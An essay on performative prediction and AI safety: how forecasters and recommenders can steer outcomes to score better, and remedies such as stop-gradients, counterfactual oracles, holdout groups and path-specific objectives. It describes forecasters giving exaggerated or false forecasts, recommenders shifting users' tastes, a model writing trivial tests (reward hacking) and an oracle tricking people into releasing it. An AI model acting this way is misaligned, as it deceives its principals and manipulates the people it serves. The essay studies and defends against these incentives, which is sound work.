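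An experiment could distinguish steering from overconfidence. Researchers could train a model on settled questions, then describe the subscription company to it and explain how the account managers respond to its scores. Under the policy of neglecting low scorers, both steering and overconfidence would push the forecast above the honest 0.60. Under the discount policy, overconfidence would still raise the forecast, but steering toward the best Brier score would lower it to 0.575. Because 0.575 is close to 0.60, the researchers would need many repetitions or a policy with stronger effects.

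## Does training on outcomes treated as fixed remove the incentive?

The steering incentive is one term in the slope of the expected loss, so a developer can try to remove it by leaving that term out of training. The company publishes a forecast, records the renewal rate, and then improves the forecast as if that rate were constant. Treutlein and Hudson analysed this kind of training in a post, and their results also appear in an appendix to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. They showed that this training favours true forecasts over exaggerated ones, but when several forecasts would be true, the one it reaches depends on where training starts.

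### Deleting one term

The slope of the expected score is the pull towards the truth, g′(p)(f(p) − p), plus the steering incentive, f′(p)g(p). A stop-gradient, a command in machine learning software, keeps the value of f(p) but sets its slope to zero. This removes the steering incentive and leaves only the pull towards the truth. As long as the scoring rule has some curvature at p, this pull is zero only where f(p) = p, so training can settle only at a fixed point.

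Monthly retraining moves the renewal forecast from 0.80 towards the honest 0.60. The distance from 0.60 shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size each month, so after six months it is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Under the discount policy, the forecasts overshoot 0.60 each month, going from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.6125, but they also converge on it. Training does not stop at 0.575, even though that forecast has the best expected Brier score under the discount policy.

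The result depends on what the training algorithm differentiates. Ordinary training takes the slope of the score for an outcome that has already happened. At a forecast of 0.60, each renewal pulls the forecast up with a strength of 0.8 and each departure pulls it down with 1.2, so the pulls cancel when there are 60 renewals for every 40 departures.

A developer who switches to a policy-gradient method loses this protection. This is the kind of reinforcement learning that finds the exaggerated forecast when each forecast gets its own outcome. Treutlein and Hudson add that a system that learns the average score of each possible forecast, then picks the one with the highest average, would also move toward 0.80.

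### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call full retraining *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round, the firm fits the best model to the data that its previous model caused, then deploys the new one. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
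- The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Two models that are one unit apart cause data that are at most ε apart, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βε. Since the average loss has a curvature of at least γ, a change of βε in the slope can move the minimum by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, retraining brings the two models closer together. Each further round shrinks the distance by at least the same factor, so retraining leads to the same model from every starting point.

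For a single probability under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the renewal example it moves the outcome by 0.4 points, so each month's error is 0.4 times the previous month's.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. If the loss is linear in the parameters, retraining can swing between two extremes forever, however weakly the forecasts influence outcomes. With the Brier score, it can fail when people react too strongly. Suppose the discounts were so generous that, near 0.60, each extra point in the forecast lowered the renewal rate by 1.5 points. Starting from 0.62, retraining would move the forecast to 0.57, then 0.645, then about 0.53, and each forecast would miss the resulting renewal rate by more than the last.

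Smaller steps prevent this overshooting. In *repeated gradient descent*, the company moves its forecast only part of the way towards the latest outcome before publishing again. If it moved a fifth of the way each time, its forecasts would go from 0.62 to 0.61 to 0.605. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, with small enough steps, this method converges to a nearby fixed point whenever the response's slope at that point is below 1, even if it is steeply negative.

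Perdomo and colleagues give a stricter condition for their own guarantee, but it seems stronger than necessary. They simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people who could change three of their ten recorded features. None of the settings met the condition, yet repeated gradient descent still converged when people reacted weakly. It diverged when they reacted strongly.

Beyond the threshold, where retraining can't find a stable model, no cleverer algorithm is likely to work in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for squared loss and data that respond linearly. But it describes the worst case for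 models with many parameters. If the forecast is a single probability and the response is continuous, the company can publish 0.5, see whether the outcome is higher or lower, and keep halving the range. Ten trials would bring it within about a tenth of a percentage point of a stable forecast.

Other recent results relax the condition for particular kinds of data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where only part of the data reacts to the model. If half of the data doesn't react, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable normalisation or regularisation, even a small signal that the model doesn't affect can make retraining converge despite strong feedback. This is useful to a firm that wants its model to stop changing, but less useful to a principal who wants honest probabilities, because a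 regularised score isn't proper.

### Stability on average

None of this helps when a threshold means no forecast can come true, as with the government that imposes social distancing when it forecasts many Covid-19 cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites schools in Wisconsin, where pupils who score below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

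Farina and Perdomo's solution is to let the firm draw a model at random from a mixture of several. They start from *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model round by round so that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that, however people respond, an even mixture of all the models such an algorithm deployed is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on average over the data the mixture causes. The approximation improves with more rounds.

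Suppose the government uses the share of past periods that had many cases as its forecast for the next period. The forecast approaches 50 per cent, and periods with many and few cases alternate. No constant forecast would have done better on this record, and the Brier loss approaches 0.25, the lowest any forecast can reach here. Yet each forecast is badly wrong about its own period, because the government announces roughly even odds when the exact number it announces determines whether there will be many cases.

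A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a firm has to try. They point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. With their earlier method, the number of releases grows as a power of the desired precision, but with the new one it grows roughly with the logarithm. They also prove that when people respond weakly and smoothly, the firm can average the parameters of the mixture to get one stable model, and so go back to a single forecast that is true by itself.

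Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy in general. One can always predict social events accurately, in Perdomo's sense, but the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

### Old records, regret and small traders

The government's rule of forecasting from its whole history resembles the *backward-facing oracle*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018. This forecaster learns to minimise its average loss over all past outcomes, which its current forecast can't change. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the response is continuous and the forecasts converge to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that probability is a fixed point. The proof doesn't establish that the forecasts converge. In the renewal example the forecasts do converge, but slowly, because the early records stay in the average. If the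 company fits the average exactly, its forecasts go from 0.80 to 0.68, 0.656 and 0.645.

Low regret can also guarantee honesty, depending on how regret is defined. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who knows each forecast p, and therefore the probability f(p) it causes, but not the outcome. The best such expert always reports f(p). Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected shortfall in each round is (p − f(p))², so its average regret vanishes only if its average error does. This standard is stricter than the one Farina and Perdomo use. The government's forecasts of 50 per cent fail it, because an expert who knew the distancing rule would have predicted every period perfectly.

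An earlier definition of regret, by Jagadeesan and colleagues, compares the forecaster's score with what another forecast would have earned on the outcomes that other forecast would have caused. A forecaster with low regret in this sense ends up at the performatively optimal forecast, and so still steers outcomes. A developer who reads that an algorithm has low regret should therefore check what the algorithm was compared with.

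Prediction markets come close to a fixed point without a stop-gradient. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader submits a forecast and gets a proper score for it, while the outcome responds to the weighted average of all the forecasts. Call this average m, and let trader i have weight wᵢ and forecast pᵢ. In equilibrium,

$$|p_i - f(m)| \le w_i\,\left|\frac{f'(m)\,g(p_i)}{g'(p_i)}\right|$$

This is the earlier formula for a forecaster's error, multiplied by the trader's weight. Small traders therefore behave like the many independent firms described above. A hundred equal traders forecasting renewals would settle at about 60.07 per cent.

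One large trader can make the market average inaccurate. If a single trader has half the weight and the rest are tiny, the large trader forecasts 63.6 per cent and the small traders forecast 60.9 per cent, which is the true renewal rate. The market average is then 62.3 per cent. The model also assumes that every trader knows how the outcome responds to the market, which real traders would have to guess.

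### Putting the incentive back

A stop-gradient affects each update but not the choice between training methods, which can have the same selection effect as A/B tests. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that compares the total loss of each version. Suppose the subscription company starts from a forecast of 0.80 and tests monthly retraining against leaving the model alone for a year. The average Brier loss is about 0.239 with retraining and 0.232 without it. The company would conclude that retraining makes its forecasts less accurate and would keep the exaggerated forecast.

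Firms may also have a good reason to restore the incentive to steer outcomes. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that retraining can converge to the worst model available. In a simple version of their example, a firm chooses θ between −10 and 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. If the firm treats z as fixed, its best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and moves it toward zero. But z changes with θ, so the firm's actual loss is −0.25θ². A firm that starts at θ = 10 has a loss of −25, which rises to about −14 after one round and approaches zero, the highest possible value, as retraining continues. With a wider range of θ, the gap in loss between the model that retraining converges to and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

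This is a serious objection to stability as a general goal, but a weaker one when the aim is an honest probability. In the example, the loss directly rewards a firm for moving the outcome, as revenue did in the pricing example. Under the Brier score, a true forecast never has an expected loss above 0.25, so honesty can't raise the expected loss by more than that. In the renewal example, the increase is 0.008. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model and then minimising performative risk directly, which restores the term that the stop-gradient removed. That suits a firm that cares about the loss itself, but not one that wants an honest probability.

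### Which true forecast?

In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true. Retraining moves away from 60, because the response there has a slope of 1.225 and small errors grow. From a start just below 60 per cent, it ends at 10, and from a start just above, it ends at 90. Starting at 59 per cent, the forecast falls only to 58.8 in the first round, but after about twenty rounds it is close to 10. (A bank rarely survives a run to provide data for the next round, so it is easier to imagine the newspaper's system revising a draft, using its own estimate of how readers would react.)

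This process does not favour the outcome depositors would prefer. At both end points, the forecast matches the actual chance of a run, and the Brier losses are equal. If the starting forecast were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, the bank would end up with a 10 per cent chance of a run in three cases out of five and a 90 per cent chance in the other two.

A more capable system might search internally for a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once it is made, rather than reach one through small revisions. If it finds several, the stop-gradient objective gives it no reason to prefer any of them, so its choice would depend on whatever else it has learned to favour. If it compared their expected scores, it would again be choosing among outcomes, even though it reported only true forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson warn that searching for fixed points could itself lead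 a system to optimise outcomes, with bad consequences.

They still think a stop-gradient makes a forecaster safer, for two reasons. First, honest forecasts are better information to act on. A principal could restrict the system to questions with only one fixed point, and an acceptable one, but a score-maximising forecaster might not report truthfully even then. Second, an outcome that depends on starting conditions is less dangerous than one a system has selected to raise its score.

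The first reason seems sound, at least where a true forecast exists. The second depends on the case. With a random start, the average chance of a run is 42 per cent, while a forecaster that maximises its Brier score announces that a run is certain and makes the chance 94.6 per cent. For a second bank with the same curve but the outcomes reversed, the forecaster scores best by announcing that there will certainly be no run. This lowers the chance of a run to 5.4 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under the random start. Averaged over the two banks, both methods give a 50 per cent chance of a run.

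Unplanned outcomes aren't better on average in simple cases like these, so their advantage has to come from cases with many possible outcomes. There, a system that looks for the most predictable outcome may find something extreme that nobody would have chosen, whereas starting conditions have no particular tendency towards extremes. This is a reasonable argument for caution with very capable forecasters, though it matters less for a renewal model with a single fixed point.

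A principal can sometimes also set the starting conditions. A newspaper that began with a forecast of 5 per cent would end at 10. It wouldn't need to know the whole response curve, only that 5 per cent is on the safe side of the divide. If it began with a model trained on records from a banking panic, the first forecast might be above 60 per cent, and honest retraining would take it to 90.

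## Can a forecast be scored in a world where nobody acted on it?

A stop-gradient makes the training algorithm treat the outcome as a constant, although people still read the forecast and react to it. A principal could instead make the outcome truly independent of the forecast, by sometimes hiding the forecast from everyone and scoring the forecaster only on those occasions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system rewarded in this way a *counterfactual oracle*. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions.)

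### Hiding the forecast at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke had an extreme case in mind, a very capable system that might use its answers to trick people into releasing it. The procedure works the same way for a renewal model:

1. The principal asks about something a machine can measure later, such as whether a customer renews.
2. The forecaster gives its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
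3. With a small probability h, a random draw hides the forecast from everyone.
4. If the forecast is hidden, an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and pays the forecaster under a proper scoring rule.
5. Otherwise the forecaster gets nothing for that round, and people read the forecast and act on it.

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* explains that, in machine learning terms, the forecaster trains on rounds where its forecast is hidden. People use the forecasts published in other rounds, but the forecaster doesn't learn from those rounds.

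Let q₀ be the probability of renewal when nobody sees the forecast. The expected payment for a forecast p, and its slope, are

$$h\,S(p,q_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h\,g'(p)\,(q_0-p)$$

This slope contains only the incentive to report the truth, with no steering incentive, because a hidden forecast can't change q₀. The forecaster may still strongly influence readers in published rounds, but it earns nothing for those rounds. Its only best report under a strictly proper rule is therefore q₀, even when several different forecasts would come true if published.

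Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Hidden forecasts had no effect on profits. After a published forecast, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden rounds, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published rounds. A company that would have made 6 got a forecast of 6 and then made 7.8, whereas the only forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The experiment confirms the algebra, but this network couldn't plan how to exploit its readers, so the experiment doesn't test whether hiding forecasts restrains a system that could.

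### Leaks, later rounds and other forecasters

The argument fails if a hidden forecast can reach anyone, or if the forecaster can tamper with the automated scorer. A more ordinary problem is that users who can't see an answer may ask again in other words, as Rubi and Johannes expect in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Suppose the company hides one customer's score, and an account manager then asks how likely that customer's whole department is to renew. The new answer may change the outcome the company uses to score the hidden forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If a capable forecaster expected the second question, its hidden forecast would no longer describe a world without forecasts.

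The forecaster must also gain nothing from influencing other rounds. Subscriptions renew every year, and a published score might make a customer more predictable next year, when the company could hide the new score and use it to reward the model. Training on one hidden round at a time gives the model no credit for this influence. But if the company compared several models by their total scores over five years, it could end up keeping one that steers customers, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

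Rubi and Johannes also show that using two counterfactual oracles can bring back the problem of multiple fixed points. Suppose the oracles are two newspapers forecasting the same bank run, and readers who see only one forecast respond to it as in the earlier example. Each oracle is scored when its own forecast is hidden and its rival's is public, so it does best by forecasting how likely a run is once readers have seen the rival's forecast. Both could therefore settle at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Neither gains by steering the outcome, because nobody sees the forecasts it is scored on.

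### A correct forecast of a different world

In the renewal example so far, 0.60 has been both the renewal rate when the score has no effect and the forecast that stays true after publication. At a real company these two numbers may differ, because account managers will do something even when they have no scores. Suppose that without scores they answer support tickets in order of arrival and call nobody, and 50 per cent of customers renew. The counterfactual forecast is then 0.50. When the company publishes it, managers give customers the attention that goes with a score of 0.50, and 56 per cent renew. The forecast is six points too low for the customers who receive scores, although it is correct for customers without them.

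Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because the person asking already knows that, once they have read the answer, they will not be in the world it describes.

How much this matters depends on what the principal wants to know. Suppose the discount policy gives no discount to customers whose scores are hidden or equal to 1. If 40 per cent of the customers with hidden scores renew, the counterfactual forecast is 0.40. Publishing it triggers discounts that raise the renewal rate to 70 per cent. The forecast is off by 30 percentage points, but it tells the company what would happen without a discount, which the company needs to know when deciding whether to offer one.

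Warnings work in the same way. In the stylised Covid-19 example, no published forecast can come true, but the counterfactual forecast is simply that there will be many cases without distancing. The government reads this, imposes distancing and prevents those cases. But the subscription company's finance department needs to know how many customers will actually renew, and a forecast of 50 per cent would make its budget wrong.

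Researchers working on *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, have tried more than one answer to this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system what would happen if its output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. Nobody has to actually hide the output. But if the premise contradicts the training data, probability theory doesn't determine an answer, so any number could seem valid. The proposal also adds a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm.

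*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what would happen if a given forecast were published. The consequences of published forecasts are not fed back into the training run. Separate code, which people can audit, chooses among the forecasts that would come true. For the subscription company, the predictor would supply the response curve and the code would pick 0.60. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them much by accident. The argument is theoretical, and both conditions would need evidence from a real system.

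Heitzig would publish a range instead. If the response is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, the range runs from the outcome if no answer is published to the fixed point reached by repeatedly updating from there. For renewals, the updates go from 0.50 to 0.56, then 0.584, and approach 0.60, so the answer is "50 to 60 per cent". This gives the company both of the numbers it might want. It assumes that announcing a range never causes an outcome outside those its individual numbers would cause. The method also requires estimating how people would react to reports that have never been published, a problem Heitzig leaves open.

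### Holdout groups and spillovers

Scoring only the hidden forecasts takes a lot of data. If the company has 10,000 customers and hides 1 per cent of their scores, it gets 100 scored outcomes a year, enough to estimate one overall renewal rate with a standard error of five percentage points. To reduce the standard error to one point, it would need 2,500 hidden scores, and so 250,000 customers. A newspaper that published a forecast every month and hid one in a hundred would get a scored outcome about once every eight years, on average.

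*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this problem by hiding the forecast only inside the model the system uses for planning. The answer is then only as accurate as the model's representation of a world without forecasts, which perhaps nobody has observed.

In practice, a firm or hospital can use a *holdout group*, a random set of people whom it treats without looking at their scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores, because successful treatment makes high-risk patients look safe in the records used for retraining. Patients in the holdout group don't receive care guided by the score, so their records don't have this bias. A larger group makes the next version of the score more accurate but leaves more people without the benefit of the current one. The paper gives methods for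 finding the best size and applies them to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The group that nobody acts on has to be chosen at random. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a subscription business that offered discounts mainly to subscribers who seemed likely to leave. Although these subscribers were at higher risk, their retention rates were mostly higher than those of subscribers who got no discount. A model retrained on these records without accounting for the discounts could rate the highest-risk subscribers as the least likely to leave.

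Even a randomly chosen holdout group can be affected by the scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the example of a social network that shows some users more of a certain kind of content, which they then share with users in the control group. At the subscription company, account managers have limited time, so if they call high scorers first, customers in the holdout group wait longer whenever the model gives other customers high scores.

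This restores some of the steering incentive, because the model's published scores now affect the outcomes that determine its reward. The earlier limit on a forecaster's error under the Brier score, half its influence, still applies. If raising all the published scores by ten points moved the holdout group's renewal rate by one point, the forecast with the best expected score could be wrong about that group by up to five points. That is much lower than the 20-point limit when the company scores the forecasts it has published.

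Spillovers can also distort a firm's estimate of how much its scores change behavior. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) notes that the error can go in either direction. In simulations for *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), spillover into neighboring control groups pulled the estimated effect toward zero. With the strongest spillover tested, the raw estimate was 8.3 units too low, and the best statistical adjustment reduced that error only to 7.8.

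A firm can hold out whole offices or regions that have little contact with the rest, though this leaves it with fewer independent groups to compare. The holdout can also affect everyone else. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work between pairs of users, such as a new way of sending messages. The platform switches such a feature off for a pair if either user is in the holdout. If a fifth of users are held out at random, the others lose the feature on about a fifth of their connections, so an experiment on them will understate the feature's effect unless the analysis corrects for this.

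### Excluding one route of influence

A recommender can't be useful without influencing what people watch, so its developers may want to exclude only some kinds of influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political views are one of their examples. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Ordinary training maximises the expected return E[U(a, Z_a)], in which Z responds to the action. The *path-specific objective* is

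$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

The agent gets credit for everything its action would achieve if the delicate part, Z, developed as it would under the default. If Z is the renewal, this amounts to the counterfactual oracle's objective, except that a calculation replaces the hidden rounds.

They illustrate it with an agent fetching an ice cream. The short path earns a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The long path earns only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it can still respond to a change it has no incentive to cause.

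They also tested the objective in the news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. To select among recommenders, they scored each one as if interests had stayed at their starting point, followed a simple rule or developed under random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping reduced drift early on but increased it later.

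The drift continued, because even random recommendations change readers' interests in this simulation. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, so that unintended influence does little harm. The calculation also requires the developers to know how readers' interests would have developed under the default while everything else followed the actual recommendations. A simulation can calculate this, but beyond a single step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions.

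In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try a related method on language models. They reward each step on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness, and ignore what happens later. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and their method prevented this. They say it can't stop a model from exploiting its reward within a single step, such as by flattering a user. The same limit applies to an exaggerated renewal forecast scored on the renewal it causes, because making the forecast is a single step.

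### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, discourage the change itself, whether or not the recommender had an incentive to cause it. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the chosen item as a list xₜ, so that engagement is the product uₜ·xₜ. Their recommender maximises the expected total of

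$$u_t\cdot x_t \;+\; \nu_1\,u_0\cdot x_t \;+\; \nu_2\,u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\cdot x_t$$

Here u₀ represents the user's initial tastes, uₜ with the label "rnd" represents the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created scores lower than one the user would have liked anyway.

They tested this on simulated users, some of whose possible tastes made their choices less random. The recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users towards predictable tastes. With equal weights on the three terms, the average totals per user were:

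| Recommender | Engagement under actual tastes | Under initial tastes | Under tastes from random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by leading users to items that their original selves would, on average, have slightly disliked. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum, so its rise is less impressive than it looks. The method still worked when Carroll and colleagues replaced the true rules of the simulation with a model learned from past choices, with a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. This result is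 more useful for a real platform. Real tastes probably change in more complicated ways than simulated ones, and the method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices.

Both baselines are questionable. Using initial tastes penalises a recommender for introducing someone to jazz, even if the person is glad of it. A stream of random videos is a poor stand-in for having no recommender, because without one people would find videos through friends or search. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how users' tastes would change if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such users.

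The subscription company also has to choose a baseline. If it neglects customers with hidden scores, as it neglects those with a score of 0, the counterfactual forecast of renewal will be 0.36. If it gives them the attention it gives customers with a score of 1, the forecast will be 0.76. Each forecast would be accurate for customers treated that way, but a manager deciding whether to call a customer needs to know what would happen both with the call and without it.

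## Do forecasts conditional on the decision remove the incentive?

A forecaster can give the manager a *conditional forecast*, which is a set of forecasts, one for each possible action, such as "76 per cent will renew with a call and 36 per cent without one". Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios without predicting which one governments will choose.

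The renewal example shows why this might help. The response f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p would arise if managers called a customer with probability p and a call raised the chance of renewal from 36 to 76 per cent. A forecast of 0.80 would then cause more renewals than a forecast of 0.60 only because it caused more calls. Hudson makes the general point that if a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction to it, conditioning on the reaction removes the forecast's influence.

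### When the action screens off the forecast

Boeken and colleagues call the condition for this *forecast-invariance*. Write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. The condition is

$$P(Y \mid A,\ \mathrm{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A)$$

where do(F) means that somebody issues the forecast F. In words, once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

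This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing outside the forecast influences both the action and the outcome. The second requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the customers get on well with their account manager and renew 90 per cent of the time after a call, while the other half renew 62 per cent of the time. The managers know who is in which half, but the model doesn't. If a high score leads managers to call everybody, 76 per cent of those called will renew. If a lower score leads them to call only the half they get on well with, 90 per cent will. The correct forecast for "customers who get a call" therefore depends on the score, even though the score affects customers only through the call.

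When the condition holds, a correct forecast always exists, even where no single number could come true, as in the stylised Covid-19 example. Suppose the forecaster there says that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. The government compares the two forecasts and imposes distancing, cases stay low, and the pair is still correct. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) uses less extreme numbers, a probability of 80 per cent without intervention and 25 per cent with it. That pair is correct whatever the government does. It is also the only correct pair, so the forecaster, unlike the newspaper in the bank run example, cannot choose among several true forecasts.

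Boeken and colleagues' first theorem concerns what one can conclude from a causal diagram alone, meaning a drawing of which things influence which. It proves that the following are equivalent:

- In the diagram, the action separates the forecast from the outcome.
- Forecast-invariance holds in every model that fits the diagram.
- Every model that fits the diagram has a correct conditional forecast.

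If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, the actual probabilities given each action are a correct forecast. If the forecast can also affect the outcome by another route, it can be self-defeating. For example, the outcome could follow a distribution P unless the forecaster predicts P for some action, in which case it follows a different distribution Q. No forecast is then correct. A particular system with such a route may still have a correct forecast, but the diagram doesn't guarantee one.

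### The forecast that nobody tests

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not be the one that pays best. Suppose a company is choosing between two marketing campaigns. Campaign A would succeed with probability 0.5 and campaign B with probability 0.25, regardless of the forecasts. The company asks for a forecast of each, runs the campaign with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster by the Brier score on that campaign. The numbers come from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who used the logarithmic score instead.

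If the forecaster is honest, the company runs A and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, the company runs B, and the expected loss is

$$0.25\times 0.75^2 + 0.75\times 0.25^2 \approx 0.19$$

The lie halves the company's chance of success. Nobody can check it against results, because the company never runs A.

The whole gain comes from the entropy term, as in the renewal example, but the forecaster now gives up less by steering. Its false number is for an option that will not be chosen, so no result will be recorded that could expose the error, as the records did in the renewal example. An auditor who compares forecasts with results will find the forecasts perfectly accurate.

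How often this harms the company depends on the campaigns' chances of success. When those chances are below one half, the less likely a campaign is to succeed, the more predictable its outcome. If three campaigns have chances of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, the forecaster's expected loss is lowest under the 2 per cent campaign, and the forecaster can get it chosen by reporting 1 per cent for the other two. If every campaign has a better than even chance, the forecaster and the company prefer the same one.

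Costs can create a conflict even then. Say a renewal is worth $100 to the subscription company and a call costs $50. A call raises the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, or $40 in expected value, so the company shouldn't make it. If the forecaster reports 0.20 instead of 0.36 for customers without a call, a call appears to be worth $56, so the managers make it. The forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.230 to 0.182.

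Markets have a related problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which run one prediction market for each possible action and cancel the markets for the actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A at 60 per cent and B at 80, while an expert believes the figures are 70 and 80. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast, and the expert thinks B's is already right, so only A's can be improved. The expert therefore raises A's forecast to 70 per cent and pushes B's below that. The manager hires A, and the expert expects to earn money for correcting A's forecast and loses nothing on the false one for B, because that market is cancelled. The manager ends up with the developer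 who the expert believes is less likely to finish on time. The expert's motive is to get paid for a correction, regardless of which developer is more predictable.

### Why a cleverer score doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm assume one forecaster, a finite list of actions, and a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that under these assumptions, no payment rule can make honesty about every action the forecaster's only best report.

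In the campaign example, suppose one forecaster believes the chances of success are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and another believes they are 0.5 and 0.1. The company runs A if either forecaster reports either pair of numbers, and both forecasters expect A to succeed half the time. They therefore expect the same payment as each other from the first report, and likewise from the second. So no payment rule can make the first report strictly better for one forecaster and the second strictly better for the other.

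A principal might settle for less: the best action and an honest forecast of its outcome, with no guarantee about the forecasts for other actions. Othman and Sandholm showed that no *symmetric* scoring rule achieves even this. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do. An honest forecaster's expected score, G, is then symmetric around a success probability of one half. Because G is also strictly convex, it is lowest there, so the forecaster prefers a campaign with a 25 per cent chance of success to one with a 50 per cent chance. A rule that gives extra reward for success can avoid this problem, but it rewards the outcome as well as accuracy.

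In these examples, the forecast for the chosen action was at least true. Boeken and colleagues' second theorem, the impossibility result mentioned earlier, removes that comfort, because it allows the principal to choose in other ways. Take a scoring rule S, and write S(F, P) for the expected score of forecast F when the true distribution is P. Suppose there are distributions P₀ and P₁ and a forecast F̃, different from P₁, such that

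$$S(P_0,P_0) < S(\tilde F,P_1) < S(P_1,P_1)$$

Under some scoring rules, including the Brier score, a false forecast of something easy to predict can score better than an honest forecast of something hard to predict. With any such scoring rule, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, there is some way of choosing actions under which the highest-scoring report is false about an action the principal may take. This theorem holds both for principals who choose by a fixed rule and for those who always give every action some chance of being chosen.

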